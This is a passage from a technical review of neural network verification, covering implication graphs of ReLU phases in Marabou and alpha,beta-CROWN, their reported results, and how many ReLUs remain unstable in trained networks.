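Some of these facts depend on the property, though. Marabou's linear program includes the negated property, so the simplex engine can also rule out a phase when every input that produces it satisfies the property. The resulting lemma holds only for inputs that violate the property, like Planet's clause "b is active" for y < 4.5. This is harmless within one query. Davis and Wu suggest reusing the graph in later queries because, they argue, its lemmas depend only on the network and the input set. That is true of implications found by forward bound propagation alone. Other implications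 can be reused only if the later query refines the earlier one, as Elsaleh and colleagues require for learned clauses.

### The graph of the small network

The small network has three unstable ReLUs, a, b and c, so it needs six probes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each probe uses plain intervals. It first narrows the input intervals to fit the assumed phase, then computes bounds forward once. As before, zero counts as active.

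| Assumed phase | Bounds that change | Phases forced |
|---|---|---|
| a active | a in [0, 2] | none |
| a inactive | x₂ in [−1, −0.1], b in [−2, −0.2], c = 0 | b inactive, c active |
| b active | x₂ in [0.1, 1], a in [0.2, 2], c in [−0.7, 2] | a active |
| b inactive | c in [0, 2] | c active |
| c active | c in [0, 2] | none |
| c inactive | B > A ≥ 0, so b is active; x₂ in [0.1, 1], a in [0.2, 2] | b active, a active |

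The six arrows form three pairs, because each one's contrapositive is also in the table. The three clauses are:

- b is inactive or a is active
- a is active or c is active
- b is active or c is active

The second clause is redundant because if c is inactive, b must be active, and then a must be active too. The clauses allow four of the eight phase patterns, the same four that remain after the Venus tests. Linear bounds would also show that an active b forces c to be active, which the interval probe does not find.

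As in Venus, the verifier has to assign zero to one phase consistently, and an error is more harmful in a graph. If the graph also held the faulty implication from Lemma 3, that c is inactive whenever a is inactive, the SAT solver would wrongly derive that a is active on every input.

Like lookahead's simulations, probes find implications that skip a layer, such as the one from an inactive p to an inactive t in the counterexample to Venus's Lemma 2. The clause for that implication also gives its contrapositive, that an active t forces p to be active, which no forward pass starting from t could find.

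### Checking and clamping phases during the search

When the search enters a subproblem, the verifier passes the phases fixed so far to a SAT solver that holds the graph's clauses. If the phases contradict the clauses, the subproblem contains no violating input, and the verifier drops it before computing any bounds. For example, it would drop a subproblem in which b and c are both inactive.

If the phases are consistent, the verifier clamps every phase they imply by writing it into the subproblem's bounds. Suppose the search on the small network splits on c first. In the half where c is inactive, the clauses force b and then a to be active, so the verifier can replace both ReLUs with linear equations. This gives c = 2x₁ ≥ 0.2, which contradicts the assumption that c is negative, so this half needs no further splits. Without the graph, the linear relaxation allows c to fall to about −0.56,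 and the search would have to split on b as well.

Elsaleh and colleagues had combined these two steps in Marabou a few months earlier, using clauses inherited from previous queries. Davis and Wu's version uses clauses from the query itself and runs the check before bound propagation instead of after.

The graph describes the query before any split, and more implications appear as phases become fixed. In the Venus example, an inactive v₉ forces g to be active only once v₁ to v₈ are inactive. Davis and Wu therefore repeat the probes, but only when no splits are in force and the verifier has fixed new phases for the whole query since the last round. The new implications don't depend on any split, so they hold throughout the search and the verifier can add them to the graph.

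These conditions exclude the most common case, in which v₁ to v₈ are inactive only because of splits. The verifier never probes in that case, so the graph never includes the implication from v₉ to g. Venus does find this implication, and includes the eight phases in the cut.

A solver like PICID undoes all its splits whenever it learns a clause with a single phase. α,β-CROWN instead works through batches of open subproblems and doesn't backtrack in this way. Davis and Wu don't explain when α,β-CROWN meets the first condition.

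### Shortening learned cuts

When the search refutes a subproblem, PICID or BICCOS derives a cut from it, which rules out a set of phases that can't all occur together in a violating input. Both methods already leave some of the splits that led to the subproblem out of the cut. Davis and Wu use the implication graph to remove more, a step known as vivification in SAT solving.

The verifier first removes any phase that the other phases in the cut imply. For example, PICID derives the clause "b is inactive or c is active" for the small network, which the interval probes missed. As a cut, this clause excludes the combination of an active b and an inactive c. The graph already contains the implication that b is active whenever c is inactive, so the phase of b is redundant and the verifier drops it. The shortened cut excludes an inactive c. This unit lemma is added to the graph and can trigger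 another round of probes.

Next, the verifier assumes all the remaining phases and follows the arrows from them. If it derives both a phase and its opposite, at most two phases of the cut are responsible, however long the cut is. Each arrow starts from a single phase, so tracing a derived phase back gives one chain, which ends at either a phase of the cut or a unit lemma. A conflict has two such chains, one for each of the opposite phases, and each contributes at most one phase of the cut. If both chains end at unit lemmas, the whole query is UNSAT. In the chain of 20 neurons used to illustrate Venus, any cut that contains "neuron 3 active" and "neuron 17 inactive" shrinks to those two phases.

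This guarantee probably matters less in practice than it seems to. A cut that contradicts the graph comes from a subproblem that also contradicts it, and the verifier should have dropped that subproblem on entry, so the check can only help if the graph has gained clauses since then. Removing implied phases can help even if the graph has not changed. For example, suppose the search fixes a as active and then b as active, and b being active implies that a is active. The check finds no contradiction, but the phase of a is redundant.

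The graph's formula also includes the shortened cuts, some of which have more than two phases. A conflict that involves these can depend on more than two phases of the cut being shortened. In that case, the SAT solver reports which of the assumed phases it used in its refutation, and the verifier keeps only those.

If none of this settles the cut, the verifier adds the cut's phases to the network one at a time, starting with those that tightened the most bounds in the original probes, and computes bounds after each addition. As soon as the bounds contradict each other, it keeps the phases added so far and drops the rest.

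Davis and Wu claim that a cut that survives this procedure unchanged is minimal for the bounding method used. But the procedure tests only the first phase, the first two and so on, not every subset. Suppose the graph is empty and the cut is a active, b active and c inactive, in that order, where the phases of b and c alone lead to a contradiction. If neither "a active" nor "a and b active" leads to one, the verifier keeps all three phases, although it could drop a.

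### Results in Marabou

Davis and Wu added the graph to Marabou with PICID and gave each query four processor cores and 20 minutes. Each table cell gives the result for PICID alone, then for PICID with the graph. States are the subproblems that the search visits.

| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts | Average time, UNSAT | Average states, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 163 | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 | 142.2 → 75.6 s | 1,724 → 795 |
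| MNIST | 251 | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 | 12.8 → 37.7 s | 16.0 → 13.3 |
| SafeNLP | 1,076 | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 | 42.5 → 25.9 s | 3,983 → 2,309 |

The abstract's figure of "up to 34%" more UNSAT answers is the MNIST result. The averages cover only solved queries, and the two configurations solved different sets. The additional queries were presumably among the harder ones, so the halved time on ACAS Xu may understate the gain on the queries that both solved.

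On SafeNLP, the verifier proved 24 more queries with the graph but found 21 fewer violating inputs, so it solved only three more queries in total. Davis and Wu attribute the loss to chance, because the graph changes the order in which the search visits subproblems and the one with the violating input may come later. But changes in order should help about as often as they hurt, and here the net effect was a loss. Davis and Wu don't report a query-by-query comparison, which would show how many queries only one of the two configurations solved. We would need that number to judge their explanation. The comparison would also show whether any queries went from SAT to UNSAT, which would mean a wrong answer.

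On ACAS Xu, both configurations found 24 violating inputs, but the graph raised the average time from 53 to 116 seconds. The graph therefore affects proofs and searches for violating inputs differently. A proof has to cover every subproblem, so removing any of them saves work, while a search can stop once it finds a violating input.

Probing took an average of 0.24 seconds per query on SafeNLP, 5.4 seconds on ACAS Xu and 135 seconds on MNIST, where the median was 38 seconds and the maximum 492. Davis and Wu report that this was less than 0.1%, 2.6% and 19.2% of the total time, respectively. Their figures are consistent with a total that includes timeouts, which make up about 90% of it on MNIST. Probing time is much larger relative to the time for a successful proof, since the median probing time on MNIST is as long as the average proof there.

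### Results in α,β-CROWN

Davis and Wu tested α,β-CROWN with BICCOS on three CIFAR-10 networks and one TinyImageNet network, with 200 queries each and time limits between 200 and 360 seconds. An attack that runs before the search found all the violating inputs, so the implication graph could only affect the proofs.

| Network | UNSAT | Average time, UNSAT | Average states | Average probing time |
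|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 5.1 → 4.3 s | 2,447 → 1,583 | 0.18 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 13.3 → 10.1 s | 4,434 → 2,713 | 0.29 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 17.9 → 16.1 s | 9,096 → 2,652 | 4.14 s |
| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 31.0 → 30.0 s | 1,684 → 1,763 | 2.86 s |

With the graph, the verifier proved one to four more queries per network, nine in total, and 79 queries still timed out. On CNN-B-Adv, the number of states fell by 71%, too much for the two newly proved queries to explain. But the average time fell by only 10%, partly because probing takes about four seconds. On TinyImageNet, the average number of states rose slightly, perhaps because the four newly proved queries needed long searches.

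α,β-CROWN probes much faster than Marabou. On CNN-B-Adv, it probed more than 2,000 ReLUs per query in those four seconds, presumably because a graphics processor can compute many probes at once.

The baseline is weaker than BICCOS's published results. Zhou and colleagues appear to have tested BICCOS on the same images, since their upper bound for each of the four networks equals the number of queries without a violating input in Davis and Wu's results.

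| Network | β-CROWN (Zhou) | BICCOS (Zhou) | BICCOS (Davis and Wu) | BICCOS with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 98 | 91 | 92 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 85 | 97 | 88 | 90 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 109 | 95 | 97 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 131 | 135 |

Davis and Wu's baseline proves about as many properties as β-CROWN, which uses no cuts. Even with the graph, it proves fewer on every network than BICCOS did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. On CNN-B-Adv it proves 12 fewer, although Davis and Wu allowed 350 seconds per query and Zhou and colleagues allowed only 200. This may be because Davis and Wu ran BICCOS without its multi-tree search or the MILP solver's cuts, both of which Zhou and colleagues' full version can use. The experiment therefore shows that the graph slightly helps a basic configuration, but not that it would help the strongest one.

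### Which part does the work

Davis and Wu report how often three of the framework's parts had an effect, averaged over the queries in which that part was active. They didn't test the framework with individual parts switched off.

| Benchmark | Queries with cut shortening | Cuts shortened, of those tried | Queries with SAT check | Subproblems dropped, of those checked | Bounds tightened by testing both phases |
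|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 27 | 17.7 of 18.5 | 147 | 8.0 of 729 | 733 |
| MNIST | 16 | 14.4 of 15.5 | 160 | 6.7 of 854 | 1,022 |
| SafeNLP | 61 | 26.3 of 27.3 | 365 | 1.5 of 211 | 3 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 20 | 81 of 364 | 27 | 47 of 796 | 214 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 43 | 86 of 293 | 55 | 64 of 1,673 | 321 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 74 | 51 of 325 | 84 | 89 of 5,279 | 721 |
| TinyImageNet | 84 | 128 of 271 | 117 | 69 of 1,040 | 590 |

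The SAT check dropped only about 1% of subproblems in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN. Clamping probably explains much of why these rates are low. For example, once a is inactive, the verifier also fixes b as inactive and never splits on it, so the subproblem that the check would have dropped is never created. As with the inherited clauses, a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a small effect.

Cut shortening almost always succeeded in Marabou, even though PICID's clauses already contain only the splits that their proofs need. Another argument may reach a contradiction from fewer phases. In α,β-CROWN, shortening succeeded in 16% to 47% of attempts, perhaps because BICCOS already removes many unnecessary phases by recomputing bounds.

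But Marabou shortened clauses in few queries. An ACAS Xu proof visits about 800 states on average, which should produce hundreds of clauses, yet Marabou tried to shorten only about 18 per query, and only in 27 queries. Davis and Wu don't explain how it chooses them. On MNIST, shortening was active in only 16 queries, so it can't account for most of the 35 additional proofs.

The MNIST proofs were also very short. All 137 together visited about 1,820 states, so the 35 additional queries, which PICID had failed to prove within 20 minutes, needed at most 52 states each on average. With so little search, the gain must come mainly from the probes before the first split, through tighter bounds, unit lemmas or implications. Tighter bounds are the most likely cause, since testing both phases tightened about a thousand bounds per query.

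On SafeNLP, by contrast, testing both phases tightened only three bounds per query, and the SAT check dropped only one or two subproblems. This leaves cut shortening and clamping as possible explanations for the 24 additional proofs.

Davis and Wu don't report how many unit lemmas or implications the verifier found, how many phases it clamped, or how often it repeated the probes. The framework is built around the implication graph, but readers can't tell from the paper whether a typical graph has ten arrows or ten thousand.

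### Comparison with Venus

Venus had a counterpart to inprocessing, since it interrupts Gurobi's search to look for implications, but Davis and Wu write that neural network verification has had none. BICCOS also searches several shallow trees for cuts before the main search starts. Davis and Wu cite BICCOS but not Venus or Venus2. Venus2 had already built a graph of this form and used it to rule out phases, so the new parts of their work are the SAT solver that reasons over the graph and the use of the graph to shorten learned cuts.

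Botoeva and colleagues use a formula to test pairs of neurons in the same or adjacent layers. Each of Davis and Wu's probes computes bounds for every later neuron at once, so it can find implications across any number of layers, including those that depend on several neurons in between. Probing needs more computation, however. For two layers of 256 unstable ReLUs, it takes 1,024 passes through the network, while Venus's adjacent-layer test takes 65,536 subtractions and comparisons once the interval bounds are known. This difference explains why Venus can repeat its tests deep in the search, whereas Davis and Wu repeat theirs only when new phases hold for the whole query.

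Venus's same-layer test can also find implications that a probe misses. Basic linear bound propagation uses an assumed phase only to replace that neuron's relaxation, which changes the bounds of later layers but not those of other neurons in the same layer. It therefore can't discover that an active b forces a to be active, unless the verifier also uses the assumption b ≥ 0 to restrict the inputs, as the interval probes did. Davis and Wu don't specify whether their probes do this. If the probes don't, the same-layer test would add implications to the graph that they can't find, and the Venus ablation suggests that such implications save time.

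## How many ReLUs remain unstable on trained networks

Building an implication graph takes two bound computations for each unstable ReLU, meaning each ReLU whose phase the initial bounds leave undecided. Tjeng and colleagues counted these ReLUs in image classifiers using their MILP verifier, which computes bounds over all images within a given radius of each test image. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, used the same verifier on networks they had trained to be easy to verify, so the two sets of counts are comparable.

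### Counts before the search

The networks in the table differ mainly in their training. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst error within the radius. This bound comes from a linear (LP) or semidefinite (SDP) relaxation of the network. The small CNN has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and the large CNN has four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons. For "pruning", Xiao and colleagues deleted tiny weights. If a ReLU kept one phase on more than 90% of the training images, they also replaced it with the identity or zero. The stability penalty is explained below.

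The counts are averages per image. The totals for Xiao and colleagues' networks follow from their layer sizes. The last column shows the share of all ReLUs that are unstable.

| Source | Network | Training | Radius | ReLUs | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST, small CNN | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | certified (LP) | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 2.4% |
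| | MNIST, small CNN | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 3.1% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | certified (LP) | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 3.6% |
| | MNIST, large CNN | certified (LP) | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% |
| | MNIST, large CNN | certified (LP) | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 1.2% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1 | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% |
| | MNIST, 2×200 | adversarial, ℓ1 | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 13.8% |
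| | MNIST, 1×500 | certified (SDP) | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 59.5% |
| | CIFAR-10, small CNN | certified (LP) | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 5.9% |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet | certified (LP) | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 1.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 1,518 | 31.6% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1 | 0.1 | 4,804 | 505 | 10.5% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 0.1 | 4,804 | 278 | 5.8% |
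| | MNIST, small CNN | same, with stability penalty | 0.1 | 4,804 | 101 | 2.1% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 0.2 | 4,804 | 198 | 4.1% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | same, with stability penalty | 0.2 | 4,804 | 108 | 2.3% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 0.3 | 4,804 | 161 | 3.3% |
| | MNIST, small CNN | same, with stability penalty | 0.3 | 4,804 | 102 | 2.1% |
| | CIFAR-10, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 2/255 | 6,244 | 360 | 5.8% |
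| | CIFAR-10, small CNN | same, with stability penalty | 2/255 | 6,244 | 234 | 3.8% |
| | CIFAR-10, small CNN | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 8/255 | 6,244 | 666 | 10.7% |
| | CIFAR-10, small CNN | same, with stability penalty | 8/255 | 6,244 | 54 | 0.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 | not stated | not stated | 6,244 | 800–1,600 | 13–26% |

On all but three of these networks, the bounds alone fix the phase of more than 85% of the ReLUs. This is why Tjeng and colleagues could verify a network with over 100,000 ReLUs in an average of 15 seconds per image.

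But some of the networks with the lowest shares of unstable ReLUs have poor accuracy. In the small MNIST network certified at radius 0.4, 91% of the ReLUs are always active, so the network is almost linear around each image. It misclassifies 26% of the unaltered test images, compared with 2% for the network certified at 0.1. The CIFAR-10 ResNet misclassifies 73%.

### What changes the count

A larger radius can only add unstable ReLUs to a fixed network. When Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius on three networks trained for 0.1, the count rose on all three. On the small LP-certified CNN it jumped as soon as the radius passed 0.102, so training had stabilized the ReLUs for hardly more than the intended radius. The table doesn't show this growth because each network there was tested at the radius it was trained for. Across Xiao and colleagues' pruned MNIST networks, the count even falls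 as the radius grows.

Tjeng and colleagues tested how much the verifier gains from computing bounds over only the small input set. When they instead computed the bounds over all possible images and imposed the radius afterwards, the average solving time on the small LP-certified CNN rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from 1.9 to 650.

In the pruned MNIST network for radius 0.1, the share of unstable ReLUs also rises with depth, from about 2% in the first layer to 12% in the second and 32% in the third. Only the pixels vary in the first layer, but each later layer receives outputs whose ranges have already widened, and errors in earlier bounds carry over into its own.

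Better bounds reduce these errors. In the third layer of the same network, which has 100 neurons, plain interval arithmetic counts 70 ReLUs as unstable. Interval arithmetic that first merges always-active neurons into the next layer counts 43, and linear programs count 32. The method makes no difference in the first layer, where intervals are exact, and little in the second. Some of the 32 may also be stable, because the linear programs relax the unstable ReLUs of earlier layers, although Xiao and colleagues call the linear programming counts exact.

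Training has the largest effect on the number of unstable ReLUs. Adding ℓ1 regularization to adversarial training cut that number from 1,518 to 505 on the small MNIST network. This fits the first-layer formula, in which the width of a neuron's range is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights. Deleting weights below 0.001 in magnitude barely changed the count but halved the solving time, because the linear programs became smaller.

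Certified training can also favour stable ReLUs, because relaxations are loose only for unstable ones. The effect depends on the relaxation. LP-certified networks have few unstable ReLUs, while 60% are unstable in the SDP-certified network.

### Training for stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues go further and penalize instability directly. For a neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, they add the following term to the training loss, multiplied by a small weight:

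−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative exactly when the ReLU is unstable. A neuron with bounds [−0.9, 2] has u·l = −1.8 and contributes 0.66 to the penalty. If training raises the lower bound to −0.1, the contribution falls to −0.66, and at [0.2, 2], where the ReLU is stable, it is −0.89. Because tanh changes smoothly, training can follow its gradient, whereas a function that only checked whether l and u have the same sign would have no useful gradient. However, tanh flattens out for very unstable neurons. The gradient is practically zero at [−5, 5], so the penalty mainly affects neurons that are already fairly close to stable.

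Training has to recompute the bounds at every step, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic to compute them. Interval arithmetic never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable, so the penalty applies to every unstable neuron. The penalty also applies to some neurons that are already stable, which restricts the network unnecessarily.

The next table shows the effect of the penalty on the pruned network, with the value without the penalty listed first. A query counts as proven only if the verifier finished within 120 seconds.

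| Data and radius | Test accuracy | Proven robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 6.43 → 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.41 → 1.13 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.80 → 2.78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.75 → 13.50 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.91 → 22.33 s |

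On MNIST, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At radius 0.1, a stronger penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without a penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered accuracy by a full percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points at the smaller radius and 10 points at the larger. At radius 8/255, it made the network much easier to verify, nearly tripling the share of images proven robust, but it may also have made the network less robust. Without the penalty, the true robust share lies between 7.09%, the share proven, and 31.28%, the share on which attacks failed. With the penalty, it lies between 20.27% and 22.74%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

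### Counts from the 2026 implication-graph experiments

Davis and Wu report how many unstable ReLUs their verifier probed per query. If the verifier repeats probes during the search, the same ReLU may be counted more than once, so these figures can exceed the number of ReLUs that were unstable at the start.

| Benchmark | Queries | Queries with probing | Unstable ReLUs probed per query |
|---|---|---|---|
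| ACAS Xu | 163 | 147 | 182 |
| MNIST | 251 | 160 | 353 |
| SafeNLP | 1,076 | 365 | 105 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 27 | 863 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 55 | 1,239 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 84 | 2,286 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 117 | 1,700 |

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so up to 61% of them were unstable. That share is far higher than on most of the image classifiers, probably because many ACAS Xu properties cover large ranges of positions and speeds instead of a small box around one input.

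The averages cover only the harder queries, those in which the verifier probed. For CNN-A-Adv, an attack found violating inputs for 100 of the 200 queries. The verifier probed in only 27 of the other 100, presumably because it had proven the rest with its initial bounds. An average over all 200 queries would probably be lower.

The figures for the two CNN-A networks fall within the range that Zhou and colleagues give for a network with 6,244 ReLUs, so the CNN-A networks probably have the same architecture. If so, about 14% and 20% of their ReLUs were unstable. In Xiao and colleagues' pruned network of the same size, 6% were unstable at radius 2/255. Besides the selection of harder queries, ℓ1 regularization and pruning may explain the gap, since they greatly reduced the number of unstable ReLUs on MNIST.

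### How many ReLUs implications fix

None of the papers on Venus, Venus2, lookahead branching and the implication graph reports how many implications the verifier found or how many ReLUs those implications fixed.

An average ACAS Xu query has 182 unstable ReLUs, which form 16,471 pairs. Each pair can have at most two implications, counting an implication and its contrapositive as one, because a third would fix the phase of one of the neurons. The graph could therefore contain anywhere from zero to about 33,000 implications.

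For convolutional networks, we can narrow the range in the first layer. Two neurons that share no pixels can't constrain each other, because the pixels vary independently. If both are unstable, all four combinations of their phases occur. In the small MNIST CNN, each first-layer neuron depends on a window of 4×4 pixels, and neighbouring windows are two pixels apart, so a neuron's window overlaps only with those at its own position and the eight around it. With 16 filters per position, at most 143 of the other 3,135 neurons in the layer, or less than 5%, can constrain a given neuron. Deeper neurons depend on larger parts of the image, so this argument excludes fewer pairs there.

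### ReLUs fixed after a split

The Reluplex paper reports that splitting on 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest, but it gives no count. Verifiers can also miss ReLUs that a split has fixed if they keep using old bounds. According to Zhou and colleagues, branch-and-bound implementations on graphics processors usually compute the bounds of the hidden layers once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the output bound. On the network with 6,244 ReLUs, recomputing all the bounds can take ten seconds per subproblem.

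Their method, Clip-and-Verify, updates the hidden bounds with much less computation. It treats each split as a linear constraint on the inputs. In the small network from the first section, an active b = x₂ − x₁ means that x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. To bound a = x₁ + x₂ from below, the verifier picks a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds β(x₁ − x₂) to a. This term is never positive in the subproblem, so

a ≥ (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

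Interval arithmetic gives the minimum of the right side as −0.9 + 1.1β for β up to 1 and 1.1 − 0.9β for larger β. This lower bound is largest at β = 1, where x₂ cancels and the bound equals 0.2, so neuron a is active.

With more inputs, the minimum is still a concave, piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where an input's coefficient becomes zero. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and finds the best β exactly, without a linear programming solver. Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping. With several splits, the method uses one multiplier per constraint and improves them one at a time.

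Deeper neurons are not linear functions of the inputs, so the verifier uses the linear bounds it computed at the start. If a split makes a neuron active, the neuron's linear upper bound must be at least zero, which is again a linear constraint on the inputs. If no allowed input satisfies the constraints, the verifier drops the subproblem.

Relaxed clipping takes 0.3 seconds instead of ten because it uses the constraint only to shrink the range of each input, then recomputes all hidden bounds from the saved linear expressions. In the small network, this is also enough to show that a ≥ 0.2. But shrinking each range separately loses information. For the neurons a′ = x₁ + x₂ and b′ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 from the Venus section, relaxed clipping fails, as interval propagation did, while complete clipping proves that a′ is at least 0.5 whenever b′ is active. The same calculation could help Davis and Wu's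 probes find implications within a layer.

Complete clipping needs a separate calculation for each neuron, so Zhou and colleagues apply it to the unstable neurons that seem most important for the output bound. On benchmarks with ReLU splits, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proven properties from 121 to 131 on cifar100-2024 and from 138 to 144 on tinyimagenet-2024.

The largest reduction in subproblems, 96%, was on a control benchmark where the verifier splits the input set. The verifier proved 40 properties on it with or without clipping. On ACAS Xu, where the verifier also splits the input set, complete clipping cut the subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and let the verifier prove one more property. On NN4Sys it halved the number of subproblems, but the total time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The main comparisons include subproblems, time and proven properties,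 but not how many ReLUs clipping fixed.

Marabou's proofs come closer to a count, since they record each bound that the solver derives through an activation function as a lemma. In the experiments of *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the average ACAS Xu proof had about 302,000 entries, consisting of these lemmas and the refutations of the final subproblems. Deleting the lemmas that no later step needed left about 59,000 entries, so most of the bounds derived this way were not needed for the proof. These are not counts of fixed ReLUs, because a lemma can tighten a bound without fixing a phase.

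### Why k fixed ReLUs save less than a factor of 2ᵏ

Fixing k unstable ReLUs divides the number of conceivable phase patterns by 2ᵏ. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the stability penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 177 on average, which corresponds to a factor of 2¹⁷⁷, or about 2 × 10⁵³. The average solving time fell only by a factor of 13, which is less than 2⁴. The true speedup is somewhat larger, because about 3% of the queries without the penalty reached the time limit and were counted as 120 seconds each. The penalty also changed the weights, so the networks differ in more than which ReLUs are stable. But neither effect comes close to explaining the difference between 13 and 2¹⁷⁷.

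Fixing a ReLU or deducing an implication removes a branch only where the search would otherwise have split. Tjeng and colleagues counted the search nodes for the 11 combinations of network and radius in the table. In nine of them, the median image required no splits. On the ResNet, which averaged 1,906 unstable ReLUs, the solver explored at most 5,022 nodes for any image within the time limit.

Many patterns are also impossible from the start. Each first-layer ReLU changes phase along a flat boundary in the input space, and n such boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most

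C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n boundaries. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 50 ReLUs in its first layer. These can produce at most 2,369,936 patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ if the phases were independent. Fixing one of the 50 lowers the maximum to 2,138,410, a reduction of 10% instead of half.

The ReLUs that are easiest to fix also tend to matter least. For bounds [−0.01, 2], the linear relaxation overestimates the output by at most about 0.01, and for [−1, 1] by up to 0.5. Slightly tighter bounds can fix the first neuron, but the search would rarely have split on it because its relaxation is almost exact.

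The number of unstable ReLUs only roughly predicts how hard a query is. The SDP-certified network averages 298 unstable ReLUs and takes 312 seconds per image, while the ResNet averages 1,906 and takes 15 seconds. The bounds alone rule out about seven of the nine wrong classes on the ResNet, but none on the SDP-certified network. Difficulty also varies between images on the same network. The 2×200 network has only 55 unstable ReLUs on average and needs no splits for the median image, but one image took 103,481 search nodes.
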